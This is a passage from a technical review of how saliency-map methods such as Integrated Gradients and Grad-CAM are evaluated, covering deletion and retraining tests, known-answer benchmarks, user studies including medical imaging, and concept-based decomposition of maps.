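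The choice of replacement also affects which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, evaluated 14,000 maps for a ResNet-50 using 11 kinds of replacement, including single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking varied greatly with the replacement. The insertion ranking was more stable, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that the network represented very differently from ordinary photographs. *Back to the Baseline* suggests that insertion favours whichever method returns the image to something familiar in the fewest steps. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score had been proposed as a remedy, but the resulting rankings still depended on the replacement.

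This problem arises even with a linear model, such as the first section's formula for an investor's final capital, 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂. If removing an investment means setting it to zero, removing *x*₁ loses more money, so a deletion test gives a better score to a map that ranks *x*₁ first, as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline does. If removal means subtracting $500 from an investment, the loss is $525 for *x*₁ and $5,000 for *x*₂, so the plain gradient scores better because it ranks *x*₂ first.

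Picard and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. With zero as the replacement, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are among the best possible methods, and with added random noise, they conclude, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are. (Their noise is never negative, so adding it to an input with a positive weight raises the output on average. Strictly, the best order is therefore the reverse of the gradient's, but it still depends only on the weights.)

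None of the standard replacements removed information well without making the images unnatural. A generative model filling the gap in the husky photograph could replace snow with more snow, and the class score would hardly fall. For each network, Picard and colleagues instead compute a replacement image that brings the input to the network's last layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise than the standard replacements.

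Selvaraju and colleagues changed less of the image at a time, covering one patch after another and measuring how much the class score changed. They ranked the patches by that change and compared the ranking with each map. The rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, so neither map agreed closely with the effects of covering the patches.

Uninformative maps can also easily do well on some scores. Average Drop measures how much confidence the network loses when it is given only the parts of the image that the map highlights. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that a map highlighting the whole image can get the best possible score, because nothing is removed. Adding a second score that penalises large maps doesn't fix this, since the paper constructs uninformative maps that do well on both.

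### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues dealt with unfamiliar images by training new networks on them. Their test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels (a fixed share of each image) with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the highest-scoring pixels were the informative ones, the new network should be much less accurate. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and used three image collections (ImageNet, food and birds).

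They first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the useless inputs had mattered. With retraining, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones remained.

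On photographs, the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map and took 15 times the computation. Two related methods, which square the noisy maps before averaging them or take their variance, did far better than random.

Retraining raises a new objection, because the new network may not use the same evidence as the original. Suppose either the ears or the tail is enough to identify the class, and the original network uses only the ears. A correct map leads the tester to remove the ears, but the new network learns to use the tail and stays accurate, so the correct map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems and test several levels of removal, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once every copy of the information is gone.

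The shape of the removed area also affects the results. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and a related test, ROAD. One plausible reason is that neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can learn to fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. This would help Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth blobs. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and found that Grad-CAM was among the best methods, while Integrated Gradients did poorly. The bias doesn't fully explain Integrated Gradients' poor results, though, because randomly chosen pixels are also scattered, and removing them lowered accuracy at least as much.

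### Tests with known answers

Another approach is to build the model or the data so that the correct answer is known in advance. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Rao, Böhle and Schiele arrange four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and compute a map for the class of one of them. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that photograph's cell, so a map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. If the network processes the whole grid at once, attribution in another cell may still be correct, for example when the two cells show different breeds of dog, which share many features.

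In a stricter version, DiFull, each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier, so the other three can't affect its class score. Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same class in opposite corners. This exposes methods that highlight anything typical of the class, whether or not the network can use it. In one grid, Grad-CAM highlighted a second butterfly that had no influence on the score, probably because it gives each channel a single weight. That also made it highlight the unusable strip of the masked network described earlier.

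Rao and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is also unfair, because Grad-CAM normally explains only what happens after the last convolutional layer, whereas Integrated Gradients explains the whole network. When they applied every method at the same layers, treating everything before the chosen layer as preprocessing, some of the differences between methods practically vanished. Smoothing the finished maps also markedly improved some methods' scores, and smoothed Integrated Gradients did well. How much smoothing helped depended on the type of network.

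*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) tests maps on 8 × 8 pixel images designed so that a four-pixel shape, a T or an L, determines the class. When the shape appeared at random positions and angles, the highest-scoring pixel in the Integrated Gradients map lay on it 97 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for Grad-CAM. In another task, the shape multiplied the values of a noisy background. There, the Integrated Gradients map overlapped the shape less than a random map did (0.048 against 0.060), yet Integrated Gradients had the best insertion score of all the methods. The shape determines the label, but a trained network may also respond to other pixels, so a map that disagrees with the shape is not necessarily wrong.

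Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, remove this doubt by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network detects a particular group of atoms in molecules and outputs 1 if the group is present. Each atom starts with a list of numbers and repeatedly exchanges messages with its neighbours. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules, so the atoms in the group are the correct answer.

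The tests did not include Grad-CAM. In the version of the networks whose output can't exceed 1, Integrated Gradients scored an average of 0.999 across the 14 networks. The score is the probability that a random atom from the group ranks above a random atom outside it. Gradient times input scored 0.5, no better than chance, because the output had levelled off and its gradient was zero. The remaining errors of Integrated Gradients are informative because Matuszek and colleagues could trace them through the weights. For one group of atoms, the ranking was imperfect in about 15 per cent of molecules. For another, it was imperfect in only two molecules. In one of these, a carbon outside the group scored higher than some atoms in it.

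A small function shows how this can happen. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 if an atom is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the output be

*f* = min(1, ReLU(2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1))

For every real molecule, *f* equals *x*₁, so *x*₂ makes no difference. But Integrated Gradients also evaluates fractions of atoms, along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Between α = 1/3 and α = 2/3, the output rises from 0 to 1 and the gradients are 2 for *x*₁ and 1 for *x*₂, so their scores are 2/3 and 1/3. The irrelevant carbon got its score in the same way, because it helped push the network over its threshold while the other atoms were still fractions.

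Matuszek and colleagues then built a network to make this worse. It follows the same rule as one of the 14 but passes its signals through extra layers that also depend on neighbouring atoms. Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.60 per cent of molecules, though its average score was still 0.97. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the two networks give the same outputs for real molecules but not for the fractional ones along the path.

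In another network with a different design, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.71 and the plain gradient 0.79. That network represents oxygen as a list of zeros, the same way it represents a missing atom. Integrated Gradients therefore gives oxygen no credit, just as it gives black fur none when the baseline is black. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank methods. The benchmark proves that a fault can occur and helps explain why, but it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs in trained networks.

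### Where the rankings reverse

The order of Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM depends on the test, and sometimes reverses for the same network and images:

| Images and network | Test | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, pretrained ResNet-50 | Rank accuracy | 0.358 | 0.458 | Grad-CAM |
| Pets, ViT-B/16 | Rank accuracy | 0.350 | 0.313 | Integrated Gradients |
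| 8 × 8 images, shape at a fixed position | Pointing game | 0.697 | 0.000 | Integrated Gradients |
| 8 × 8 images, shape at a fixed position | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.463 | 0.442 | Grad-CAM |
| Rendered 3D scenes, ResNet-18 | Pointing game | 0.290 | 0.002 | Integrated Gradients |
| Rendered 3D scenes, ResNet-18 | Overlap with the objects | 0.109 | 0.129 | Grad-CAM |

The rows on pets come from *Scaling Vision Models* and the others from Katakam.

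Resolution explains much of the pattern. Grad-CAM's grid was 3 × 3 cells for the tiny images and 2 × 2 for the 3D scenes, so its highest point was unlikely to land on a small target. A broad blob can still cover many large objects better than scattered pixels do. Grad-CAM scored highest on overlap, but this means little because a random map scored 0.130.

Which method scores better also depends on the type of network. On the pet images, Grad-CAM had higher rank accuracy than Integrated Gradients for all nine convolutional networks and lower rank accuracy for both vision transformers, where Grad-CAM's result depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of layer.

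Tests often disagree about methods other than these two as well. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Richard Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular faithfulness measures correlate weakly and that the method ranked highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another. Results can also depend on which form of a single measure is used. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compares maps from four methods, including Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, with several candidates for the correct answer, using a "soft" and a "hard" form of each measure. On simple two-dimensional images, switching between the forms reversed about one in six pairs in the rankings and changed which candidate matched best for one of the four methods. On three-dimensional images, it changed the best match for two.

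Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible, but averaging the results into one score would hide that the tests measure different things. A developer who wants a map to locate the husky in a photograph can rely on the pointing game, but learning whether the network used the snow requires a deletion test, preferably repeated with several kinds of replacement for the deleted pixels.

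## Do saliency maps help people judge a model?

A saliency map can do well in a pointing game or a deletion test and still be of little use to people. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies and finds that automated scores typically disagree with how well people perform tasks using the maps. In some of the studies, people answer questions about the model, such as what it will predict or whether it has a fault. In others, they answer questions about the image, such as which bird it shows or whether it contains a tumour. Maps help more often with questions about the model, though those results are also mixed.

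### The studies by Grad-CAM's developers

To test whether people could tell which class a map was for, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing two kinds of object, made a map for each kind, and asked 43 online workers which of the two a map depicted. The workers were right 61.23 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Guided Grad-CAM therefore helped, but workers still often chose the wrong object. The Guided Backpropagation maps gave no usable clue, as expected of maps that barely differ between classes.

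In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, on photographs that both had labelled correctly. A rating of +1 meant that VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable, and +2 clearly more reliable. The average rating was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation, so the workers favoured the better network without seeing either one make a mistake. But the study compared only one pair of networks, and the workers may have favoured VGG-16 because its maps look tidier. Both methods also fail the test of random weights, so how good their maps look is weak evidence about the network.

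A third example from the same paper had no participants, but it makes a better case for Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on similar pictures but poorly on a test set with balanced numbers of men and women. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers checked the training images and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network, which was then more accurate on the balanced test set.

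The map was useful here because it highlighted hairstyle, which has no bearing on whether someone is a doctor. This led the researchers to suspect a bias, which they confirmed by counting images and retraining. But they might have found the bias without the map. Their test set was already balanced by gender, so sorting the errors by gender would have shown the same pattern.

### Predicting what the model will do

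Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output on a new image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this ability in 64 people with technical backgrounds. For each of 14 new photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples and the network's results on them, then predicted whether the network would recognise the cat or horse in the new photograph. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples. These maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back from the output score, dividing it among the units in each layer. Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.045).

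Participants overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right 67.3 per cent of the time when it was right only 42.9 per cent of the time. Across all groups, they predicted the result correctly for 79.4 per cent of the photographs that the network got right, but for only 36.7 per cent of those where it missed the animal. Maps help little with a missed animal because the network detected hardly any evidence for them to highlight.

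The maps did change what people noticed. For participants who saw maps, 83.9 per cent of the features they thought the network was using were things a map can highlight, such as legs and ears, compared with 54.6 per cent for participants without maps. Those with maps also mentioned colour and background less often. The maps could therefore mislead people if the network depends on something like overall contrast, which has no specific location in the image.

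Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 online participants and three tasks. One network told huskies from wolves by the background, another separated two families of leaves that look alike to a layperson, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants studied five examples at a time, with or without maps, and then predicted the network's output on seven new images that had no maps. They did this three times. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds:

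| Task | No map | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| Leaves | 75.2 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| Foxes | 59.9 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 55.6 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies, where it raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The gain from Integrated Gradients was not statistically significant in that task. With the leaves, Integrated Gradients gave a significant improvement and Grad-CAM did not, although their averages were close. Resolution may explain part of this, since Grad-CAM's blurry maps can mark a snowy background but not the veins or edge of a leaf. A separate group saw maps that highlighted the eye-catching parts of an image and were computed without the network. These maps made little difference in the first two tasks, so the benefit did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

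No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because attribution shows where to look but not what to look for. If both foxes' ears are highlighted, a viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, size or something else. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when the regions were more alike. The correlation is strong, but it comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways. Scores on the deletion test did not predict which methods would help people, and if anything, methods with better scores helped less.

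### Catching the model's mistakes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three other methods in 19 studies, each with 50 online participants. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with the saliency map for the species the network predicted, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that knowledge of birds would not help. With Grad-CAM, participants believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions, but also 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

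In a harder task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. They picked correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong. They also had to identify the species the network had predicted, and did so 53.6 per cent of the time when the network was wrong. The maps evidently gave them some idea of what the network had predicted, but almost none of whether the prediction was wrong.

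People nevertheless like having explanations. Participants said that a model without them would need to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for them to prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. This preference is a reason for caution about studies that measure only trust. For example, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, a 2026 paper on gradient maps, had 65 graduate students rate whether each map was sufficient to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. High ratings are a good sign only if people give lower ratings when the model is wrong.

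*HIVE* left out information that a user would normally have, such as the predicted label. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included it. They showed 320 laypeople an image, the network's label and its confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heat map or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The test images were an even mix of correctly classified photographs, misclassified ones, and ones altered to fool the network:

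| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Confidence score and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence score and a map of the most noticeable object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Confidence score and three similar training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on this mix. The results were better for ordinary ImageNet photographs, once the researchers weighted them by how often each kind occurs. The network alone, using a fixed confidence threshold, correctly accepted or rejected labels 80.79 per cent of the time. People shown confidence scores reached 84.79 per cent, and people also shown heat maps reached up to 88.77 per cent. But one of the three kinds of heat map came from a program that finds the most noticeable object and ignores the classifier, so some of the gain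 may come from drawing people's attention to the object rather than from explaining the network.

On ordinary photographs of dogs, people who used heat maps did worse than the network alone. Most of them could not tell similar breeds apart, and highlighting a dog's body doesn't help with that. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00 per cent accuracy, and the six who used similar training images averaged 76.67 per cent, though these groups are too small to support firm conclusions. The researchers left Integrated Gradients out of the main study because its maps were too noisy to be useful in a pilot.

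### Faults nobody suspects

In the experiments with huskies, participants had several examples in which the background revealed the fault. A developer may not have such examples, or may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by planting misleading cues in training images. In one case, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so a network estimating bone age could identify this group by the tag. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

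The researchers compared maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests. On the X-rays, Integrated Gradients highlighted the tag for the network that relied on it, scoring 0.67, but it also scored 0.46 for a network that did not. On photographs of dogs with a tag, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77 respectively. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, and a developer should check by removing the tag. None of the attribution methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

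Adebayo and colleagues then looked at X-rays without the tag, as a developer unaware of it might. The Integrated Gradients maps of the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35. They conclude that the maps give no clear warning of the fault. By their own rule of thumb, 0.35 is weak similarity, so the maps did differ, but a developer rarely has a sound copy of the same network for comparison. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods and argues that some of them may be able to detect unknown cues.

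Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The study tested SmoothGrad but neither Integrated Gradients nor Grad-CAM. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad, it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about misleading cues, while a sound classifier still got 4. The maps made people more doubtful of the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it. Its median rating fell to 2 only in the group that had both a warning and a method that tests for named concepts.

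Interviews with professional developers give a more favourable picture. According to Müller, developers use maps to form and test ideas about which features a model relies on, and some notice faults even when the model classifies an image correctly. But they tend to stop looking once they find one apparent problem, sometimes based on a few examples. They may then not know whether the problem affects the whole dataset or what to do about it.

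### When is the location enough?

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared saliency maps with having no explanation. Maps improved performance in at least one comparison in 55.3 per cent of them, made no difference in 70.2 per cent and made it worse in 29.8 per cent. The figures overlap because one study can report several results. They also give no idea of how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis. The breakdown by task is more informative:

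| Task | Did maps help? | What the viewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bias or fault | Usually | Whether the model uses something it shouldn't |
| Learning to tell unfamiliar classes apart | Yes, in the few studies available | Which part to examine |
| Understanding why a model confuses similar classes | No | Which property of the same part matters |
| Naming everyday objects | No convincing evidence | Usually nothing more |
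| Expert diagnosis from medical images | Usually not | What the highlighted tissue means |

A location is most useful when the suspicious feature occupies its own region, like the snow behind a husky. It can also be enough for learning about leaves, because a person can examine the highlighted part in several examples and work out which property matters. With the foxes, location doesn't separate the classes because the same parts matter for both. Müller describes a study in which maps helped people recognise a misleading cue but not wrong training labels or layers whose weights had been reset. The last two faults have no location in the image, and participants mostly ignored the maps and relied on the predicted labels.

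Whether a saliency map helps also depends on whether the model is right. When people are judging the model, maps help mostly with wrong predictions, because highlighting in an odd place is a warning sign. Maps help people classify the image themselves only if the model's prediction is correct, since highlighting in the wrong place misleads them. A user who doesn't yet know whether the model is right can't tell whether the map will help.

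### Doctors and medical images

Sayres and colleagues (2019) studied doctors who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage caused by diabetes, with the help of a model's predictions and Integrated Gradients maps. According to Müller's review, the maps helped doctors decide whether disease was present only when the model was right, and could also lead them to diagnose disease in healthy eyes. Rescaling may contribute to these false diagnoses, because it makes even weak evidence look bright. Two other medical studies in the review found that maps were usually no more helpful than no explanation, and a study of experts looking for mines in sonar images found no gain in accuracy.

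*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much better result. Three radiologists read 912 scans, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But some of the improvement may come from reading the same scans twice. A highlighted nodule also shows the radiologist that the model found something there. To measure what the map itself adds, a study would need to show one group of radiologists the model's prediction without a map, and show each radiologist a given scan only once.

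The same study compared the maps with outlines that radiologists had drawn around the lesions. On average, the overlap between map and outline was 72 per cent of their combined area, and the map's highest point lay on the lesion in 91 per cent of cases. This is far better than the result for collapsed lungs in the previous section, so success with one disease and network does not guarantee success with another. The few lesions that Grad-CAM missed were typically faint or less than 3 millimetres across, and are probably among those a doctor would most want help with.

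Medical papers often use saliency maps as illustrations. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, on screening chest X-rays for tuberculosis, shows maps from Grad-CAM and a second method for five X-rays that the model correctly called abnormal and five that it wrongly called abnormal. The two methods mostly highlighted similar regions, which is some evidence about where the model found its signal, but the patients in the second group had nothing abnormal to find. *Multimodal deep learning approach for frailty classification* shows maps for two patients per class, and the highlighted regions on their chest X-rays have no consistent anatomical location. Frailty affects the whole body, so it is unclear what a correct map would look like.

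Some researchers consider test results when they choose a method. *Deep Learning-Based Long Term Mortality Prediction in the National Lung Screening Trial* uses Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, and avoids Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM because they failed the randomisation tests.

Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, survey more than 100 studies of tissue images. They recommend Grad-CAM for a quick check that a model is responding to tissue and not to pen marks or folds in the slide. They consider heat maps alone insufficient for clinical use, and want researchers to test whether covering a highlighted region changes the prediction and whether the maps stay consistent between hospitals and scanners. Few studies run all these tests, and most judge a map by whether it looks reasonable. Integrated Gradients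 can also take hours to explain one slide of billions of pixels.

Innani and colleagues report that neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor the European CE marking system specifies how much evidence an explanation needs. A panel of 37 cancer experts recommended explainability for AI tests but did not consider it essential, and put accuracy and reliability on new patients first. That order is reasonable, given how little maps have improved diagnosis so far. Pathologists also reason about properties such as gland structure and the number of dividing cells, which a heat map does not identify.

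## Why split a saliency map into parts?

Experts explaining an identification usually describe the features they point to. Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues interviewed birdwatchers and radiologists about pictures for *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning* (2022). One birdwatcher, shown what looked like a Bell's vireo, circled the bill and described it as slightly thicker than a warbler's, then circled the eye and described a faint, broken ring around it. A saliency map would mark the bill and the eye but would not describe them.

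They also tested how much the descriptions matter. 336 students learned to tell apart three pairs of similar bird species by guessing the species in each photograph and then seeing the right answer. One group also saw arrows labelled with the distinguishing features, another saw heat maps of the same features, and a third saw only the answer. The researchers drew the heat maps by hand, so an algorithm's errors could not affect the result. Students with labelled arrows needed significantly fewer photographs to reach nine right answers out of ten, but students with heat maps were not significantly faster than those who saw only the answer.

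The result suggests that even a perfect map can leave out what people need. However, these students were learning about birds, not about a network, and people in Colin and colleagues' leaf experiment managed with locations alone.

However, an explanation of a network should not always resemble an expert's. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same data, starting from different random weights. For a bird with two field marks, Grad-CAM highlighted one mark for the first network and the other for the second. A faithful explanation of either network should list only the mark that network uses, even though a field guide should list both.

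### Where and what

Selvaraju and colleagues and Sundararajan and colleagues both acknowledge that their methods leave open why a network made its prediction. Finer detail in a map is of limited help. In an Integrated Gradients map of a retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores around the edges, and inferred that the network focuses on the boundary. This inference is plausible, but a network that compared a lesion's colour with its surroundings might well produce the same pattern.

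*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a saliency map as many internal processes laid on top of each other. In the paper's map for a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the brightest part is the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The map doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered. Separate maps for each channel showed that the dotted texture of the plumage contributed most. The head probably looked brighter because its contribution fell on a small area, while the dots covered much of the body.

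In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) give an example where the parts help explain a mistake. A ResNet-50 labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". An ordinary heat map shows only where the evidence was, but their method found two influential concepts, which they call "dirt" and "ski pants". These make the error easier to understand, because photographs of shovels often contain dirt, or people in ski trousers clearing snow.

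Maps for different outputs can also look alike. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a dog whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are essentially the same. Anyone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found similar maps for "brown upperparts", "striped breast" and "short bill" in networks that first predict named properties of a bird and then use them to predict its species. Either the network used the same pixels for all three properties or the maps failed to separate them, and we can't tell which from the maps alone.

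Another experiment supports splitting less than it seems to. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps and judged whether the object in a photograph or a caption printed on it mattered more to a network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. But the caption and the object were in different places, so an accurate map could have separated them without being split. The maps or the way people read them must have failed for some other reason.

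### Scoring internal features

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) propose scoring what the network detects in its hidden layers instead of scoring pixels. They argue that a pixel means little without its neighbours, that its value changes with the brightness and contrast of the photograph, and that it is far removed from an idea like "Labrador retriever". With their approach, a developer can ask whether a floppy ear, detected at a certain position, raised the score for "Labrador retriever".

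They picture a layer's activations as a cube, with two sides for the position in the image and one for the channel. Every cell of the cube can have its own contribution to the class score. A saliency map adds up the contributions of all the channels at each position. One can also add up all the positions for each channel, which shows how much each detector contributed but not where. Both sums lose information, as a layer with two channels and two positions shows:

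| | Left | Right | Total for the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe channel | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ear channel | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total for the position | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The saliency map, in the bottom row, is uniform, and the channel totals are equal. Only the four separate numbers show that the stripes matter mostly on the left and the ears mostly on the right.

Displaying every cell is impractical because the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 alone has 100,352 of them. Many channels tend to be active together, so Olah and colleagues look for a small number of groups that combine channels and positions.

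### What the sum hides

Before its final ReLU, a Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of feature maps, and very different weights can give the same sum. Suppose a stripe channel is exactly twice as active as an ear channel at every position:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear channel | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Stripe channel | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Map if stripes have weight 1 and ears 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
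| Map if stripes have weight 0 and ears 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

One network uses only stripes and the other only ears, but their maps are identical. A network with a weight of 3 for stripes and −4 for ears also produces the same map, although ears count against the class.

The difference matters when the photograph changes. If the networks end in global average pooling, both give this photograph a class score of 3, the average of the four values. Suppose someone paints over the stripes, which reduces the stripe channel to zero and leaves the ear channel unchanged. The score of the network that uses stripes drops to 0, while the other network's score remains 3.

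The problem remains even when no two channels are exactly proportional, as is likely in a real network. For one photograph, a VGG-16 map gives 196 equations for 512 unknown weights. Infinitely many sets of weights satisfy them, so we can't tell from the map which channels the network relied on.

Contributions with opposite signs can also cancel. Suppose the evidence for and against "tiger cat" at four positions is as follows:

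| | Flank | Ear | Collar | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions that raise the score | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Contributions that lower the score | −3 | −1 | −5 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The flank, the collar and the wall look equally dark, although the flank contains strong evidence for and against the class that cancels out, the collar counts against the class, and the wall has no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the signs to find evidence against a class. Doing that here would brighten the collar but leave the flank dark.

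The ReLU helps Grad-CAM locate objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues removed it, the localization error rate on ImageNet photographs rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. But the ReLU also hides negative evidence, which makes it harder to see what lowered the network's score for an object.

The program computes the channels' contributions before adding them up, so it can split the map by channel with almost no extra computation.

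### Dividing a score among concepts

A single channel may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, so the parts are often combinations of channels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) begins by cutting the network in two at a chosen layer. The first half, *g*, turns the photograph *x* into activations, *a* = *g*(*x*), and the second half, *h*, turns the activations into a class score, *f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)).

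At any one position, *a* is a list with one number per channel. One can write it as a sum of concept directions plus a remainder:

*a* = Σ*ₘ* *u*ₘ*d*ₘ + *r*

Each *d*ₘ is a direction that represents one concept, such as stripes, and *u*ₘ is the amount of that concept at this position. The residual *r* is whatever the chosen directions do not reproduce.

Olah and colleagues estimate a channel's contribution as its activation times its gradient. For a combination of channels, the estimate is the dot product of the combination and the gradient. A concept's score is therefore its amount times the gradient along its direction:

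*s*ₘ = *u*ₘ × (*d*ₘ · ∇*h*(*a*))

The residual's score is *r* · ∇*h*(*a*). Take three channels with activations (4, 3, 1) and a gradient of (0.5, 1, −2):

| Part | Direction | Amount | Gradient along the direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Ears | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Residual | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | | | 3 |

Multiplying each channel by its own gradient gives 2, 3 and −2, which also add up to 3, the value HiResCAM would show at this position. Repeating the calculation at every position produces one map per concept and one for the residual, which add up to the original map. The same works for Grad-CAM if we use its channel weights instead of the gradient and apply the ReLU after adding the maps.

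A channel's contribution to a prediction depends on how active it is as well as on its gradient. In an early form of splitting, Selvaraju and colleagues ranked channels by Grad-CAM weight and named the top five and bottom five. For "bookstore", the top names included "book" and "shelf", and the bottom names included "sky" and "road". A sky channel may have a strongly negative weight, but if the photograph contains no sky and the channel is inactive, it contributes nothing to this prediction.

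Gradients in a hidden layer can suffer from saturation, as they do at the pixels. Integrated Gradients avoids this by following a straight line from baseline activations *a*′ to *a*. If the baseline contains an amount *u*′ₘ of each concept and a residual *r*′, the scores become

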